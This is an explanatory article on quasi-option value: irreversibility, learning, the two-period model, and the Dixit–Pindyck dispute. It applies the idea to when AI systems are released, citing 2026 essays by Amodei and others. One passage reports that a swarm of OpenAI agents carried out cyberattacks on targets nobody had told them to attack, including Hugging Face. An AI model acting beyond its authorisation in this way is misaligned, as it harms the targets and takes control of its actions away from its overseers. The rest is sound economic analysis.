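# Quasi-Option Value, Irreversibility and the Timing of AI Deployment

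## Irreversible decisions and the arrival of information

Quasi-option value, a concept from environmental economics, is the expected gain from learning more before taking an irreversible step, compared with delaying the step and learning nothing. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and the French economist Claude Henry reached much the same result that year. They found that a planner who only weighs average benefits against average costs tends to take irreversible steps too soon if the facts will become clearer with time. Economists have since applied the idea to forests, wetlands, genetically modified crops and climate policy. In 2026 a closely related argument became prominent in the debate over how fast companies should build and release advanced AI.

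### The valley

Suppose a government owns a wild valley and can build a hydroelectric dam there, either now or in ten years. Once the valley is flooded, nobody can restore it to what it was. Engineers can predict fairly well what the electricity will be worth, but it is much harder to predict what the valley will be worth if it stays wild. Biologists may or may not find a plant there that yields a medicine, and visitors may come in large numbers or stay away. Ten more years of research would resolve much of this uncertainty.

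Two years before his paper with Arrow, Fisher studied a real choice of this kind with Krutilla and Cicchetti. *The Economics of Environmental Preservation* (Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti, 1972) examines whether to build a hydroelectric dam in Hells Canyon, on the Snake River between Oregon and Idaho, or keep it as wilderness. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses the example of a government that can keep a forest or clear it for farmland. The crops are easy to value, but the forest's ecological services are not.

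Suppose the dam would earn 20 in its first ten years and 100 after that, after deducting construction costs. The wild valley will turn out to be worth either 200 or 20, with equal chances, and all of that value comes after the first ten years.

The *expected value* of the wild valley is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Here it is half of 200 plus half of 20, or 110. A government that owned many valleys like this one would get 110 per valley on average, though no single valley would be worth 110.

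Planners also *discount* benefits, giving them less weight the later they come, partly because money in hand can earn a return and partly because most people would rather have good things sooner. At a rate of 3 per cent a year, 100 received in ten years' time is worth about 74 today, and 100 received in fifty years' time about 23. The choice of rate matters a great deal when comparing a valley, whose benefits last for centuries, with a dam, whose benefits come within decades. The figures of 20, 100 and 200 are already discounted to today's value.

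Together these give the *net present value*, the expected benefits minus the expected costs of acting now rather than never, in today's terms. The dam earns 120 in total and destroys a valley worth 110 on average, so its net present value is 10. By the usual test, the government should build it.

If the government waits ten years, it gives up the 20 that the dam would have earned in that time but learns what the valley is worth. It then keeps the valley if the value is 200, or builds the dam and collects the remaining 100 if the value is 20. The two cases are equally likely, so waiting is worth 150 on average, compared with 120 from building at once. Building today would therefore be a mistake, even though the dam passes the standard test.

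Waiting would be worth less if the government learned nothing in those ten years. It would again have to decide by the average, and would keep the valley for an expected 110 rather than build late for 100. The quasi-option value is 40, the difference between this 110 and the 150 expected from waiting when the government does learn.

It would be easy to mistake this for an argument from caution, in the sense of a dislike of gambling. It isn't one. A *risk-neutral* person judges a gamble by its average outcome alone, and so doesn't care whether they get 110 for certain or toss a coin for 200 or 20. A *risk-averse* person would accept a somewhat lower sum to avoid the coin toss. The government in the example was risk neutral throughout, since 150 and 120 are plain averages. Its gain comes entirely from being able to do different things in the two cases. (Economists also use "option value" for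 a premium that does depend on risk aversion, and financial economists use the phrase in a sense of their own.)

### What the argument needs

The OECD lists three ingredients: uncertainty, irreversibility, and the chance to learn by waiting. The valley shows why the argument needs all of them.

Without uncertainty, a government would have no reason to wait. It would build today and collect the full 120 if it knew the valley was worth 20, and it would never build if it knew the valley was worth 200.

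Suppose instead that engineers could take the dam down in ten years and restore the valley perfectly at no cost. Building now would no longer rule out having the valley later, so the government should build now, earn its 20, and decide whether to keep the dam once it has the facts. That yields 170 on average, compared with 150 from waiting.

If ten years of research would reveal nothing, waiting yields the 110 already mentioned and building yields 120, so the ordinary test is correct. Ignorance is a reason for delay only if someone can reduce it.

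Real cases rarely have these properties in pure form. Irreversibility comes in degrees. The OECD points out that a cleared forest can grow back into something that looks much like the old one, though with a different ecology. Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time whether or not anyone builds, which economists call *independent learning*. In *Quasi-Option Value*, a later defence of the idea, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) conceded that someone usually has to pay for information. But they argued that the research can go ahead while the valley is still there, because a biologist can test plants for medicines without a dam. They agreed that the case for building at least a little gets stronger where building is the only way to learn, as when an oil company drills exploratory wells.

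### Two papers in one year

The economist Allen Kneese had reviewed studies of the damage from pollution and objected that they treated a probabilistic problem as certain. In the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Arrow and Fisher asked what follows from taking the uncertainty seriously. They concluded that in some important cases uncertainty lowers the net benefit of an activity that harms the environment, so an efficient policy would generally restrict the activity to some extent.

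In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered a ring road that French planners wanted to build around Paris, and whether to preserve or destroy public forests on its route. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible decisions more often than they should, even if they are risk neutral. He named this the "irreversibility effect". He also published *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* that year.

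The mistake that both papers identified is natural, because replacing an unknown quantity with its average is standard practice in cost-benefit analysis. This does no harm if the decision has to be final today. It goes wrong when part of the decision can wait, because the average of 110 does not show that the government would do one thing at 200 and the opposite at 20. Fisher and Hanemann concluded that a planner who ignores the prospect of more information understates the advantage of preservation, or at least never overstates it, and so biases the decision towards immediate development.

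Arrow and Fisher were explicit, however, that an irreversible action may still be worth taking. Irreversibility reduces the benefits, they wrote, "which are then balanced against costs in the usual way". In the valley, the choice depends on how much the government loses by waiting ten years. If the dam would earn 60 in that time rather than 20, building at once is worth 160, more than the 150 from waiting, and the government should build at once even though it knows it may regret it.

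There is little evidence on how large the correction is in practice. The OECD describes a 2002 study of tropical forest in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty about the forest's value did justify keeping more of it, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much weight to give to the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. A 2008 survey by Corrigan and colleagues suggested a larger effect. They asked people about improving the water quality of Clear Lake in Iowa, and estimated that the chance to wait a year and learn more was worth over 75 per cent of the average amount people would pay. But they had only 158 respondents, and answers to hypothetical questions about a lake are weak evidence about how much governments would gain by waiting.

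### From valleys to AI

The argument applies beyond landscapes. The OECD also mentions work by Wesseler from 2000 suggesting that Europe stood to gain something by postponing genetically modified crops. The irreversible step there was the release of a technology, as it is with AI.

A company that has trained a powerful AI system can release it now or later. Before training, the company, or a government with authority over it, can decide whether to build the system at all. Building or releasing the system corresponds to building the dam. The losses from waiting include revenue and whatever good the system would do in the meantime. The system might destroy something less definite than a valley, perhaps the security of computer networks or people's control over AI systems.

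Uncertainty clearly applies to AI, since the people who build these systems disagree about how dangerous they are. Irreversibility applies in part. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall one whose files anyone has been free to copy, and either kind could do lasting harm before anybody reacted. Learning is the hardest condition to judge. Researchers may be able to find out what they need to know while the release is delayed, like the biologists in the valley, or they may have to build and use the systems first, in which case AI looks more like the oil wells.

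In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called on companies to buy time by improving their most capable models more slowly (Amodei, 2026). First, AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which he thought could outpace people's ability to understand and control them. Second, a swarm of agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) from OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had told them to attack, including the AI platform Hugging Face.

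Amodei had thought a pause made little sense when campaigners called for one in 2023, because he could not see what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could hardly deceive people or act coherently in the world, and he compared studying them for signs of danger to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he considered the models a "gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong. He believed developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them "even an extra year or two" before models became critically capable and they spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that he also wanted the time for more thorough testing and for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

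In terms of the valley example, Amodei is claiming that waiting would have taught people little in 2023 but would teach them a lot now. He could be wrong about this. His claim can also support continued building, since by his own account researchers have something worth studying in 2026 only because companies kept building after 2023.

Amodei wants the time for more than gathering information. Ten years of research in the valley would uncover an existing fact, whereas alignment work is supposed to reduce the risk itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) rejected the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and argued that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. To that extent, a delay gives them time to make AI safer, and quasi-option value covers only the part of its benefit that comes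 from deciding with better knowledge.

In the second essay, Amodei still described a halt to AI development as "infeasible and undesirable", but he announced some delays at Anthropic. The company delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's files from theft and to improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). OpenAI's leaders were making similar arguments. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to pass a common limit on capability until they can monitor their models better (Exame, 2026, *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura*).

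Others think the periods under discussion are far too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, Lifland (2026) argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks such a slowdown would probably need an international agreement. The government deciding whether to dam the valley did not have this problem, because nobody else could build the dam while it waited.

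## How quasi-option value is calculated

In a first example, which leaves out rivals, a single company decides when to release a powerful AI system. Releasing it brings an immediate benefit of 10. Its later use brings a further gain of 100 if the system is safe, or causes damage of 200 if it isn't. Nobody yet knows whether it is safe, but the company puts the chance that it is at 80 per cent.

The numbers are invented and the units are arbitrary. The benefits and harms include effects on everybody, not only the company's profits, and like the figures for the valley they are already in today's terms. B is the immediate benefit (10), G is the later gain (100), H is the later harm (200) and p is the probability that the system is safe (0.8).

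The calculation makes three simplifying assumptions. Nobody can withdraw the system after its release. If the company waits, it learns for certain, and at no cost, whether the system is safe. Waiting loses the immediate benefit B but none of the later gain G. All three are questionable for real AI systems, and changing them can change the answer.

### The two-period model

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, sets out the calculation in a model with two periods. In the first period, the decision-maker either takes the irreversible step (x₁ = 1) or holds back (x₁ = 0). A decision-maker who held back can choose again in the second period, between x₂ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The model represents irreversibility by requiring x₂ = 1 whenever x₁ = 1. Between the periods, the decision-maker learns θ, the unknown fact on which the later benefits depend. In the example, θ is whether the system is safe.

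Traeger compares the expected value of acting now, over both periods, with the expected value of holding back. Holding back has three possible values, depending on what the decision-maker can do and will know in the second period.

Acting now is worth V(1). The company gets B for certain, and then either gains G or loses H:

V(1) = B + pG − (1 − p)H = 10 + 80 − 40 = 50

Postponing with learning is worth Vˡ(0). The 0 means that the company holds back in the first period, and the l stands for learning. Once the company knows the truth, it releases the system if it is safe and shelves it if it isn't. So it has an 80 per cent chance of collecting 100, and otherwise gets nothing:

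Vˡ(0) = pG = 80

Postponing without learning is worth Vᵖ(0), where the small p stands for "postpone" and has nothing to do with the probability. The company can still release the system in the second period, but it has to decide on the same odds as today. A late release is worth 80 − 40 = 40 on average. That is better than the 0 it would get from shelving the system, so it goes ahead:

Vᵖ(0) = the larger of pG − (1 − p)H and 0 = 40

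Never acting is worth Vⁿ(0), with n for "never". This is 0, since a system that nobody ever releases does neither good nor harm.

As in the valley example, the gap between 80 and 40 exists because the company can act differently in the two cases. Learning can never make the result worse, because a company that knows the truth could ignore it and do what it would have done anyway.

### The decision rule

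Net present value, simple option value and quasi-option value are all differences between these four numbers.

| Quantity | Definition | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Net present value (NPV) | V(1) − Vⁿ(0) | 50 − 0 = 50 |
| Simple option value (SOV) | Vᵖ(0) − Vⁿ(0) | 40 − 0 = 40 |
| Quasi-option value (QOV) | Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0) | 80 − 40 = 40 |

Simple option value is the gain from being able to act later, compared with never acting, when the decision-maker learns nothing in the meantime. Quasi-option value is the further gain from learning. Neither can be negative, because the decision-maker can always choose not to act or ignore the new information.

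The decision rule follows in two steps. A company that expects to learn should act now only if V(1) is greater than Vˡ(0). Subtract Vⁿ(0) from both sides, and the left side becomes the net present value. The right side becomes Vˡ(0) − Vⁿ(0), the whole gain from postponing with learning rather than never acting, which is the sum of the other two quantities in the table. So the company should act now only if

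NPV > QOV + SOV

In the example, 50 is less than 80, and the company should wait. It gains 30 on average by doing so.

Comparing the net present value with quasi-option value alone would wrongly lead the company to release the system at once, because 50 is more than 40. Net present value measures acting now against never acting, but a company that waits can still release the system later. As Traeger points out, waiting loses it only the cost of the delay. Simple option value corrects for this. Comparing net present value with quasi-option value alone does work for the valley, where simple option value was zero because a government that learned nothing would not have built late.

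Now suppose that an immediate release would bring 45 instead of 10, perhaps because the system would help doctors in an epidemic already under way. Acting now is then worth 45 + 80 − 40 = 85, while waiting is still worth 80. The company should release the system now, despite a one in five chance of regretting it. Quasi-option value is still 40, because the two numbers that define it both assume the company holds back, so neither includes B.

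Economists have confused quasi-option value with the net benefit of waiting, which is Vˡ(0) − V(1). A. M. Freeman argued in 1984 that the quasi-option value of preserving land could be negative, and Fisher and Hanemann replied that he had made this mistake. With B at 45, the net benefit of waiting is −5 and quasi-option value is 40.

One can also think of quasi-option value as a charge on early release. A company that ignores the prospect of learning compares 50 from releasing now with 40 from releasing later, so it releases now. If a regulator charged it 40 for an early release, it would compare 10 with 40 and wait. If B were 45, it would compare 45 after the charge with 40 and still release now. In both cases the charge leads the company to the right decision even though it ignores learning. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, proposed calling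 this charge the "quasi-option tax" to distinguish it from the gain from learning. The two are equal in an all-or-nothing choice like this one, but not when the decision-maker can choose how much to develop.

### Why the later gain drops out

The point at which waiting stops being worthwhile is easy to find. Waiting is better than acting now when

pG > B + pG − (1 − p)H

The term pG is on both sides and cancels, which leaves

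B < (1 − p)H

So the company should wait when the immediate benefit is smaller than the chance of harm multiplied by its size. Here (1 − p)H is 0.2 × 200 = 40, so the company should wait when B is 10 but not when B is 45. Fisher and Hanemann reached the same condition for the development of land.

Surprisingly, G does not affect how much better it is to wait. If the later gain rises from 100 to 10,000, the net present value of releasing the system now rises from 50 to 7,970. Waiting is then worth 8,000, so it is still better by 30. If the gain is instead 50, waiting is again better by 30. This is because the company gets G if the system is safe, whether it releases the system now or waits to learn that it is safe and releases it then. The two policies differ only in that acting now earns B and waiting avoids H.

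In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) set out to explain why firms' spending on new plant and machinery swings so sharply over the business cycle. He showed that a firm should make an irreversible investment only if the cost of delay is greater than the probability that new information will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of that mistake. A wider spread of bad outcomes makes waiting more attractive, while changes confined to the good outcomes make no difference. This is true even for investors who enjoy taking risks. Bernanke called this the "bad news principle" in the version he published in 1983.

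Net present value can therefore be a very poor guide to timing. Bernanke noted that a firm should sometimes go ahead at once with a project that has a small positive net present value, and put off one whose net present value is arbitrarily large. Both cases can arise in the running example. With B at 45 and G at 5, releasing the system is worth 9 now and 4 later, so the company should go ahead. With B at 10 and G at 10,000, it should wait.

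Bernanke illustrated the argument with an oil shock. Foreign producers unexpectedly form a cartel, and investors in an energy-importing country can buy machines that use a lot of energy or machines that save it. Both kinds are sure to earn something, and uninvested money earns nothing, but risk-neutral investors may buy neither until they have a better idea of whether the cartel will last, because buying the wrong kind would lock them into low output. He added that investment might stop altogether if the machines all became far more profitable, but by very different multiples. The larger returns would make investing now more attractive, but the wider gap between them would make waiting to choose correctly even more attractive.

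Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, extended the principle from simple two-period examples to a firm whose possible profits rise and fall step by step with no final date. The profits that follow good news still cancel out, since the firm collects them whether it enters the market now or waits for that news. Maoz concluded, unexpectedly, that a regulation cutting only a firm's highest profits makes the project less valuable but doesn't change the level of profit at which the firm should invest.

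For AI, this means that the size of the eventual benefits does not by itself justify hurrying. Someone who wants an early release because AI will one day cure diseases also needs to argue that a delay would lose some of those cures, or make them arrive late enough to matter. The running example assumes that a delay does neither.

G matters again when delay shrinks it, as one of Traeger's examples shows. A project costs 1 and then returns either 4 or nothing, with equal chances. If the investor postpones it, all its costs and benefits are multiplied by a factor β, which is less than 1 because later benefits count for less. The net present value of investing now is 1, simple option value is β and quasi-option value is half of β. Waiting is better only if the two option values add up to more than 1, so β has to be above two-thirds. If the good outcome returned 10 instead of 4, β would have to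 be above eight-ninths, because delay takes more away from a larger gain.

### When learning is worth nothing

Quasi-option value is zero if nothing the decision-maker could learn would change the decision. Suppose an unsafe system would bring a gain of 20 instead of damage of 200. The company would then release the system whatever it learned. Postponing is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84 with or without learning, and delay would only lose the immediate benefit of 10.

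Graham-Tomasi explains that the correction for learning is the expected loss in cases where the decision-maker would reverse the decision if they could. If there are no such cases, the correction is zero, however uncertain the future is. Quasi-option value is therefore different from a general preference for knowing more.

It also means that the company can learn something from research that has no quasi-option value. Suppose that a year of testing cannot settle whether the system is safe, and can only move the company's estimate from 80 per cent to either 90 or 70 per cent, with equal chances. A late release is worth 70 at 90 per cent and 10 at 70 per cent. The company would go ahead in both cases, for an average of 40, the same as it would get without the tests. To have quasi-option value, the tests would have to be able to bring the estimate below two-thirds, below which a release is not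 worthwhile on average. If instead they had a 60 per cent chance of proving the system safe and a 40 per cent chance of lowering the estimate to 50 per cent, the company would shelve the system after a bad result. Waiting would be worth 60, quasi-option value would be 20, and waiting would again be better than acting now, but only by 10.

When the company learns the whole truth, quasi-option value in the running example is the smaller of (1 − p)H and pG. At 95 per cent confidence that the system is safe, it is only 10, because the company is unlikely to discover anything that would stop it from deploying. It rises as confidence falls, reaching about 67 when the chance of safety is two-thirds and the company, without learning, would be indifferent between deploying and shelving the system. Below that, the company would shelve the system if it learned nothing, so learning is useful because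 it might show that the system is safe. At a 50 per cent chance of safety, quasi-option value is 50, all of it from the possibility of learning that the system is safe. The value of learning this doesn't affect the choice between acting now and waiting, which depends only on B and (1 − p)H.

### The value of information

Decision theorists already measured the worth of learning by the *value of information*, which is how much better off a decision-maker is, on average, when they can learn than when they can't, assuming they make the best choice available in each case. In 1980, the economist Jon Conrad suggested that quasi-option value was the same thing.

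Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found quasi-option value to be "distinct from but bounded by" the value of information in the decision as a whole. The value of information is the lower bound, since Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, showed that quasi-option value is at least as large.

Quasi-option value differs from the value of information because it assumes that the decision-maker holds back in the first period, whereas the value of information allows them to act at once if that is better. The running example gives three different results as B changes. B is negative when an early release costs more than it brings in.

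| Immediate benefit B | Best choice without learning | Best choice with learning | Value of information | Quasi-option value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | Release later, 40 | Wait and learn, 80 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 | Release now, 50 | Wait and learn, 80 | 30 | 40 |
| 45 | Release now, 85 | Release now, 85 | 0 | 40 |

Quasi-option value equals the value of information if the company would have waited even without the prospect of learning. If the prospect of learning persuades it to wait, the value of information is smaller, because the company gives up 10 today by waiting. If it would release the system immediately in either case, the value of information is zero, but quasi-option value is still 40. Graham-Tomasi found that the two measures were equal in Conrad's numerical example only because there was no development in the first period, with or without learning.

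So it is misleading to quote a quasi-option value as the most a company should spend on safety research. In the bottom row, where B is 45, the company should pay nothing for research that requires it to wait. In the middle row it should pay up to 30, although quasi-option value is 40.

Definitions also vary. The OECD prefers to measure quasi-option value as the expected value of waiting minus the better of developing now and preserving for good. That gives 30 in the running example, and would give −5 if B were 45. This measure is close to the Dixit–Pindyck option value, which financial economists use. Estimates from different studies are directly comparable only if they use the same definition.

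### An estimate for wild corn

To calculate quasi-option value, an analyst has to specify what people might learn, how likely each finding is, and what they would do in response. Fisher and Hanemann agreed with Freeman that quasi-option value is a result of a properly structured analysis of the decision, not a separate benefit that an economist can measure and add to the others.

In their 1989 paper, Fisher and Hanemann attempted the calculation for a wild relative of corn that a search in the 1970s had found in the Sierra de Manantlán, a mountain range in the Mexican state of Jalisco. Unlike ordinary corn, the plant is perennial, so it grows back each year, and it is immune to several major virus diseases. Farmers could have wiped it out by planting the area with a modern hybrid. Fisher and Hanemann calculated what it would have been worth to keep the land wild while researchers found out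 whether they could breed a perennial crop from the plant.

They started from a simplified version of published estimates of supply and demand for corn in the United States. A successful new variety would make corn cheaper to grow, and the benefit would be the combined gain to consumers and producers. In the best case, the lowest price at which farmers would supply any corn would fall from about $1.97 a bushel to $1.25, for a benefit of $6.82 billion a year. They assumed a 25 per cent chance of any benefit. For the alternative, developing the land, they assumed a benefit of up to $7 billion and a 90 per cent chance that it would be positive.

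On these assumptions the expected future benefit of development was $3.111 billion, about four times the $0.763 billion expected from preservation. But there was some chance that the new corn would turn out to be worth more than the development, and a planner who had waited could then keep the land wild. The quasi-option value of being able to do so was $0.328 billion, so the planner should develop the land now only if the immediate benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than that amount. A planner who ignored learning would develop it for any immediate advantage.

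The estimate is more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence about the land. The supply and demand curves came from data, but Fisher and Hanemann assumed the odds of success, the best-case price and the whole distribution of development benefits. They also admitted to "cheating", because researchers had already found the plant. A study done before the discovery would have needed a survey of the area and a guess at the chance of finding anything useful there.

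Fisher and Hanemann suggested asking the planner directly as an alternative. The survey question would be how much the planner would pay for information about the future benefits of preservation and development, arriving before the next decision, on the condition that nobody builds in the meantime. Without that condition, the answer would be the value of information in general rather than quasi-option value. They conceded that this question is more complicated than the ones surveys usually include. The answer would also depend on the planner's own guess at what the research might find, which is the hardest number to supply in the corn calculation too.

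## Quasi-option value, the Dixit–Pindyck option value and risk aversion

The measure the OECD prefers resembles a quantity from finance, which some economists have taken to be quasi-option value under another name. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck brought the finance quantity to a wide audience in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), a book about when firms should make irreversible investments. The two quantities can have different values for the same decision, and each needs its own decision rule. Environmental economists also have an older "option value", which comes from people's dislike of risk and has little to do with timing.

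### The Dixit–Pindyck option value

A call option is the right, without the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. Dixit and Pindyck pointed out that a firm holds something similar when it can build a factory now or later. It has the right to pay for the factory and receive uncertain profits in return.

The Dixit–Pindyck option value measures how much better off the firm is choosing between now and later, with learning, than choosing between now and never. In the notation of the two-period model, with "max" for the larger of two numbers, Traeger writes it as

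DPOV = max{V(1), Vˡ(0)} − max{V(1), Vⁿ(0)}

In the running example, releasing the AI system now is worth 50, waiting to learn is worth 80, and never releasing it is worth 0. The Dixit–Pindyck option value is 80 − 50 = 30. If the immediate benefit B is 45 instead of 10, releasing now is worth 85, more than either alternative, so the Dixit–Pindyck option value is zero. Quasi-option value is 40 in both cases.

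The numbers differ because the Dixit–Pindyck value already subtracts what the company gives up by waiting. The company should therefore wait if the value is positive. If it is zero, the company should apply the ordinary test and act now only if the net present value is positive. This test is still needed because the Dixit–Pindyck value is also zero for a project that nobody should ever undertake. For example, a system that was certain to be unsafe would have a Dixit–Pindyck value of zero and a net present value of −190.

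Dixit and Pindyck's example is a factory that costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 this year. From next year the price will be permanently $300 or $100, with equal probability. The interest rate is 10 per cent. Building now has a net present value of $600. Waiting a year, and then building only if the price has risen, is worth $773. The Dixit–Pindyck value is the difference, $173.

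A conference paper, *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015), calculates the quasi-option value of the same factory. If the firm waited a year and learned nothing, it would still build, and the project would be worth $545. Learning raises this to $773, so the quasi-option value is about $227.

The $227 is what the firm gains, on average, by not building when the price falls. Waiting also saves it about $145, because it pays for the factory a year later, but costs it the $200 from this year's widget. Adding the first two amounts and subtracting the third gives the Dixit–Pindyck value of $173.

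The same paper describes both quantities in terms of financial options. The Dixit–Pindyck value is an option's "time value", the gap between what the option is worth and what its owner would get by exercising it today. Quasi-option value is the smaller of the values of a call option and a put option (the right to sell at a fixed price). This matches the running example, where quasi-option value was the smaller of pG and (1 − p)H. The right to release a system that proves safe resembles a call and is worth pG = 80, and the right to avoid releasing one that proves dangerous resembles a put and is worth (1 − p)H = 40.

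The paper concludes that quasi-option value has only limited use in applied work. That is reasonable if the only question is whether to wait, and Traeger agrees that the Dixit–Pindyck value is the more direct decision rule. But he thinks quasi-option value, together with simple option value, gives the decision-maker more information about the trade-off. When B is 45, the Dixit–Pindyck value is zero, as it would be if research could reveal nothing. The quasi-option value of 40 shows that learning is valuable but that the loss from delay is slightly too large. If the company could learn the same thing while losing only 20, it should wait.

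### The dispute over equivalence

Several economists have treated quasi-option value and the Dixit–Pindyck option value as identical. Coggins and Ramezani did so in 1998, when they used financial pricing methods to calculate quasi-option value. Mensink (2004), in *A comment on "An arbitrage-free approach to quasi-option value"*, objected that their approach differed from the one Fisher and Hanemann had formalised a decade earlier.

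Anthony Fisher, co-author of the 1974 paper, made the best-known claim that the two option values are equivalent. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, which contains the claim, was a working paper (Fisher 1997) before it appeared in a journal in 2000. He hoped that a proof would give environmental economists a "license" to borrow from the much larger literature on investment, including the theory of call options.

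His reasoning was that the option to postpone has value only because the decision-maker will learn something, and the information has value only because the decision-maker can postpone. The two interpretations therefore seemed to describe one thing. To prove it, he wrote the Dixit–Pindyck value as one maximum minus another, roughly

max{V(1), Vˡ(0)} − max{V(1), Vᵖ(0)}

and cancelled the terms that appeared on both sides. This left Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0), which is quasi-option value.

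The cancellation fails in the running example. The first maximum is the larger of 50 and 80, and the second is the larger of 50 and 40, so the difference is 80 − 50 = 30. Fisher's result would be 80 − 40 = 40. His step is valid only if a company that expected to learn nothing would still hold back, but this company would release at once.

Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit–Pindyck and the Arrow–Fisher–Hanemann–Henry option values are not equivalent*, pointed out the flaw and split the Dixit–Pindyck value into quasi-option value and a "pure postponement value". The pure postponement value, Vᵖ(0) − V(1), is the gain or loss from acting later instead of now when no new information arrives. In the running example this is 40 − 50 = −10, and 40 − 10 gives the correct answer of 30. According to the 2015 finance paper, Fisher conceded the point that year.

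Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, had meanwhile argued that each side was overlooking a case. Fisher assumed a planner who would preserve the land even without the prospect of learning, which is natural in conservation, while Mensink and Requate assumed an investor who would invest immediately without that prospect. They added that Hanemann had already distinguished these cases in 1989.

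Mensink and Requate's sum also assumes that waiting is the better choice. With B at 45 it gives 40 − 45 = −5, which is what the company would lose if somebody forced it to wait. An option can't be worth less than nothing, because its owner can decline to use it. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, the published version of his paper, sets out the precise relation between the two values. His working paper gives it as

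DPOV = QOV + SOV − [NPV]₊ − [Vˡ(0) − V(1)]₋

A plus sign after a bracket means that a negative number is replaced by zero, and a minus sign means that a positive number is. The first two terms together are the gain from postponing rather than never acting. The third subtracts the value of acting now, if that is positive. The last keeps the result from falling below zero when waiting is a mistake. In the running example the formula gives 40 + 40 − 50 − 0 = 30, and with B at 45 it gives 40 + 40 − 85 + 5 = 0.

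The table applies it to four versions of the example. The net benefit of waiting is Vˡ(0) − V(1).

| Version | Net present value | Quasi-option value | Net benefit of waiting | Dixit–Pindyck value | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = −5 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 45 | Wait |
| B = 10 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 30 | Wait |
| B = 45 | 85 | 40 | −5 | 0 | Release now |
| B = 10, and only a 50 per cent chance that the system is safe | −40 | 50 | 90 | 50 | Wait |

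In the first row, the Dixit–Pindyck value is larger than the quasi-option value. An early release costs 5 more than it brings in, so the company would gain 5 by waiting even if it learned nothing.

In the last row, quasi-option value and the Dixit–Pindyck value are equal. An uninformed company would shelve the system, so simple option value is zero and net present value is negative, and under these conditions Traeger's formula reduces to quasi-option value alone. Waiting is better than releasing now by 90, but the Dixit–Pindyck value excludes 40 of this, which is the loss that the company could avoid by never releasing the system.

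### The older option value

Burton Weisbrod introduced "option value" in 1964, ten years before Arrow and Fisher's paper. Graham-Tomasi's 1993 chapter on quasi-option value describes it as the value, beyond the expected value of consuming a good, that people place on keeping the good available when they don't know whether they will want it. For example, someone might pay towards the upkeep of a park they may never visit. Charles Cicchetti, Fisher's co-author on the Hells Canyon study, developed the idea further with A. Myrick Freeman in 1971. According to Fisher, he and Arrow added "quasi" to distinguish their concept from this one.

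The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* sets out the definition that economists settled on, in which option value is the *option price* minus the *expected consumer surplus*. The option price is the most that a person would pay now, before knowing how things will turn out, to keep the good available. The expected consumer surplus is the average of what the good would turn out to be worth to them, above anything they pay to use it. For a risk-neutral person the two are equal, so option value is zero.

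A risk-averse person might pay more or less than the average. Suppose someone has 100 to live on and their satisfaction is the square root of their money, a common way economists represent risk aversion. Each extra unit adds less satisfaction than the one before, so a loss lowers their satisfaction by more than an equal gain would raise it.

Suppose first that a plant in the wild valley cures an illness that this person has an even chance of catching. If the valley is flooded, the alternative treatment costs 64, so keeping the valley saves them 32 on average. Without the plant, they have an even chance of ending up with 100 or 36, whose square roots are 10 and 6. The average is 8, the same satisfaction as having 64 for certain, so they would pay up to 36 to keep the valley. Their option value is the extra 4, which they would pay because keeping the valley insures them against the cost of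 treatment.

Suppose instead that the valley is only a place to hike. There is an even chance that this person will want to go, in which case the trip would be as good as receiving 40. The average gain is 20, but they would pay at most 19 in advance. After paying 19, they have 81 if they stay at home and the equivalent of 121 if they go. The square roots are 9 and 11, which average 10, the square root of the original 100. Option value is now −1, because paying for the valley replaces a certain 100 with a gamble.

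So the sign of option value depends on whether the good is most useful when the person is badly off or when they are comfortable. The OECD notes that estimating option value requires some knowledge of people's attitudes to risk, but thinks that leaving option value out of a cost-benefit analysis probably causes no major error.

Fisher calls this concept "essentially static". The person in the examples decides once how much to pay and has no later decision that new information could improve. Quasi-option value depends on having such a decision.

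### Refusing a gamble and postponing it

Risk aversion and quasi-option value are easy to confuse because both can be reasons not to take an irreversible step today. But quasi-option value is a reason to wait and learn more before deciding, while risk aversion is a reason to decline. A risk-averse person who turns down a gamble because they find it unattractive has no reason to take the same gamble next year.

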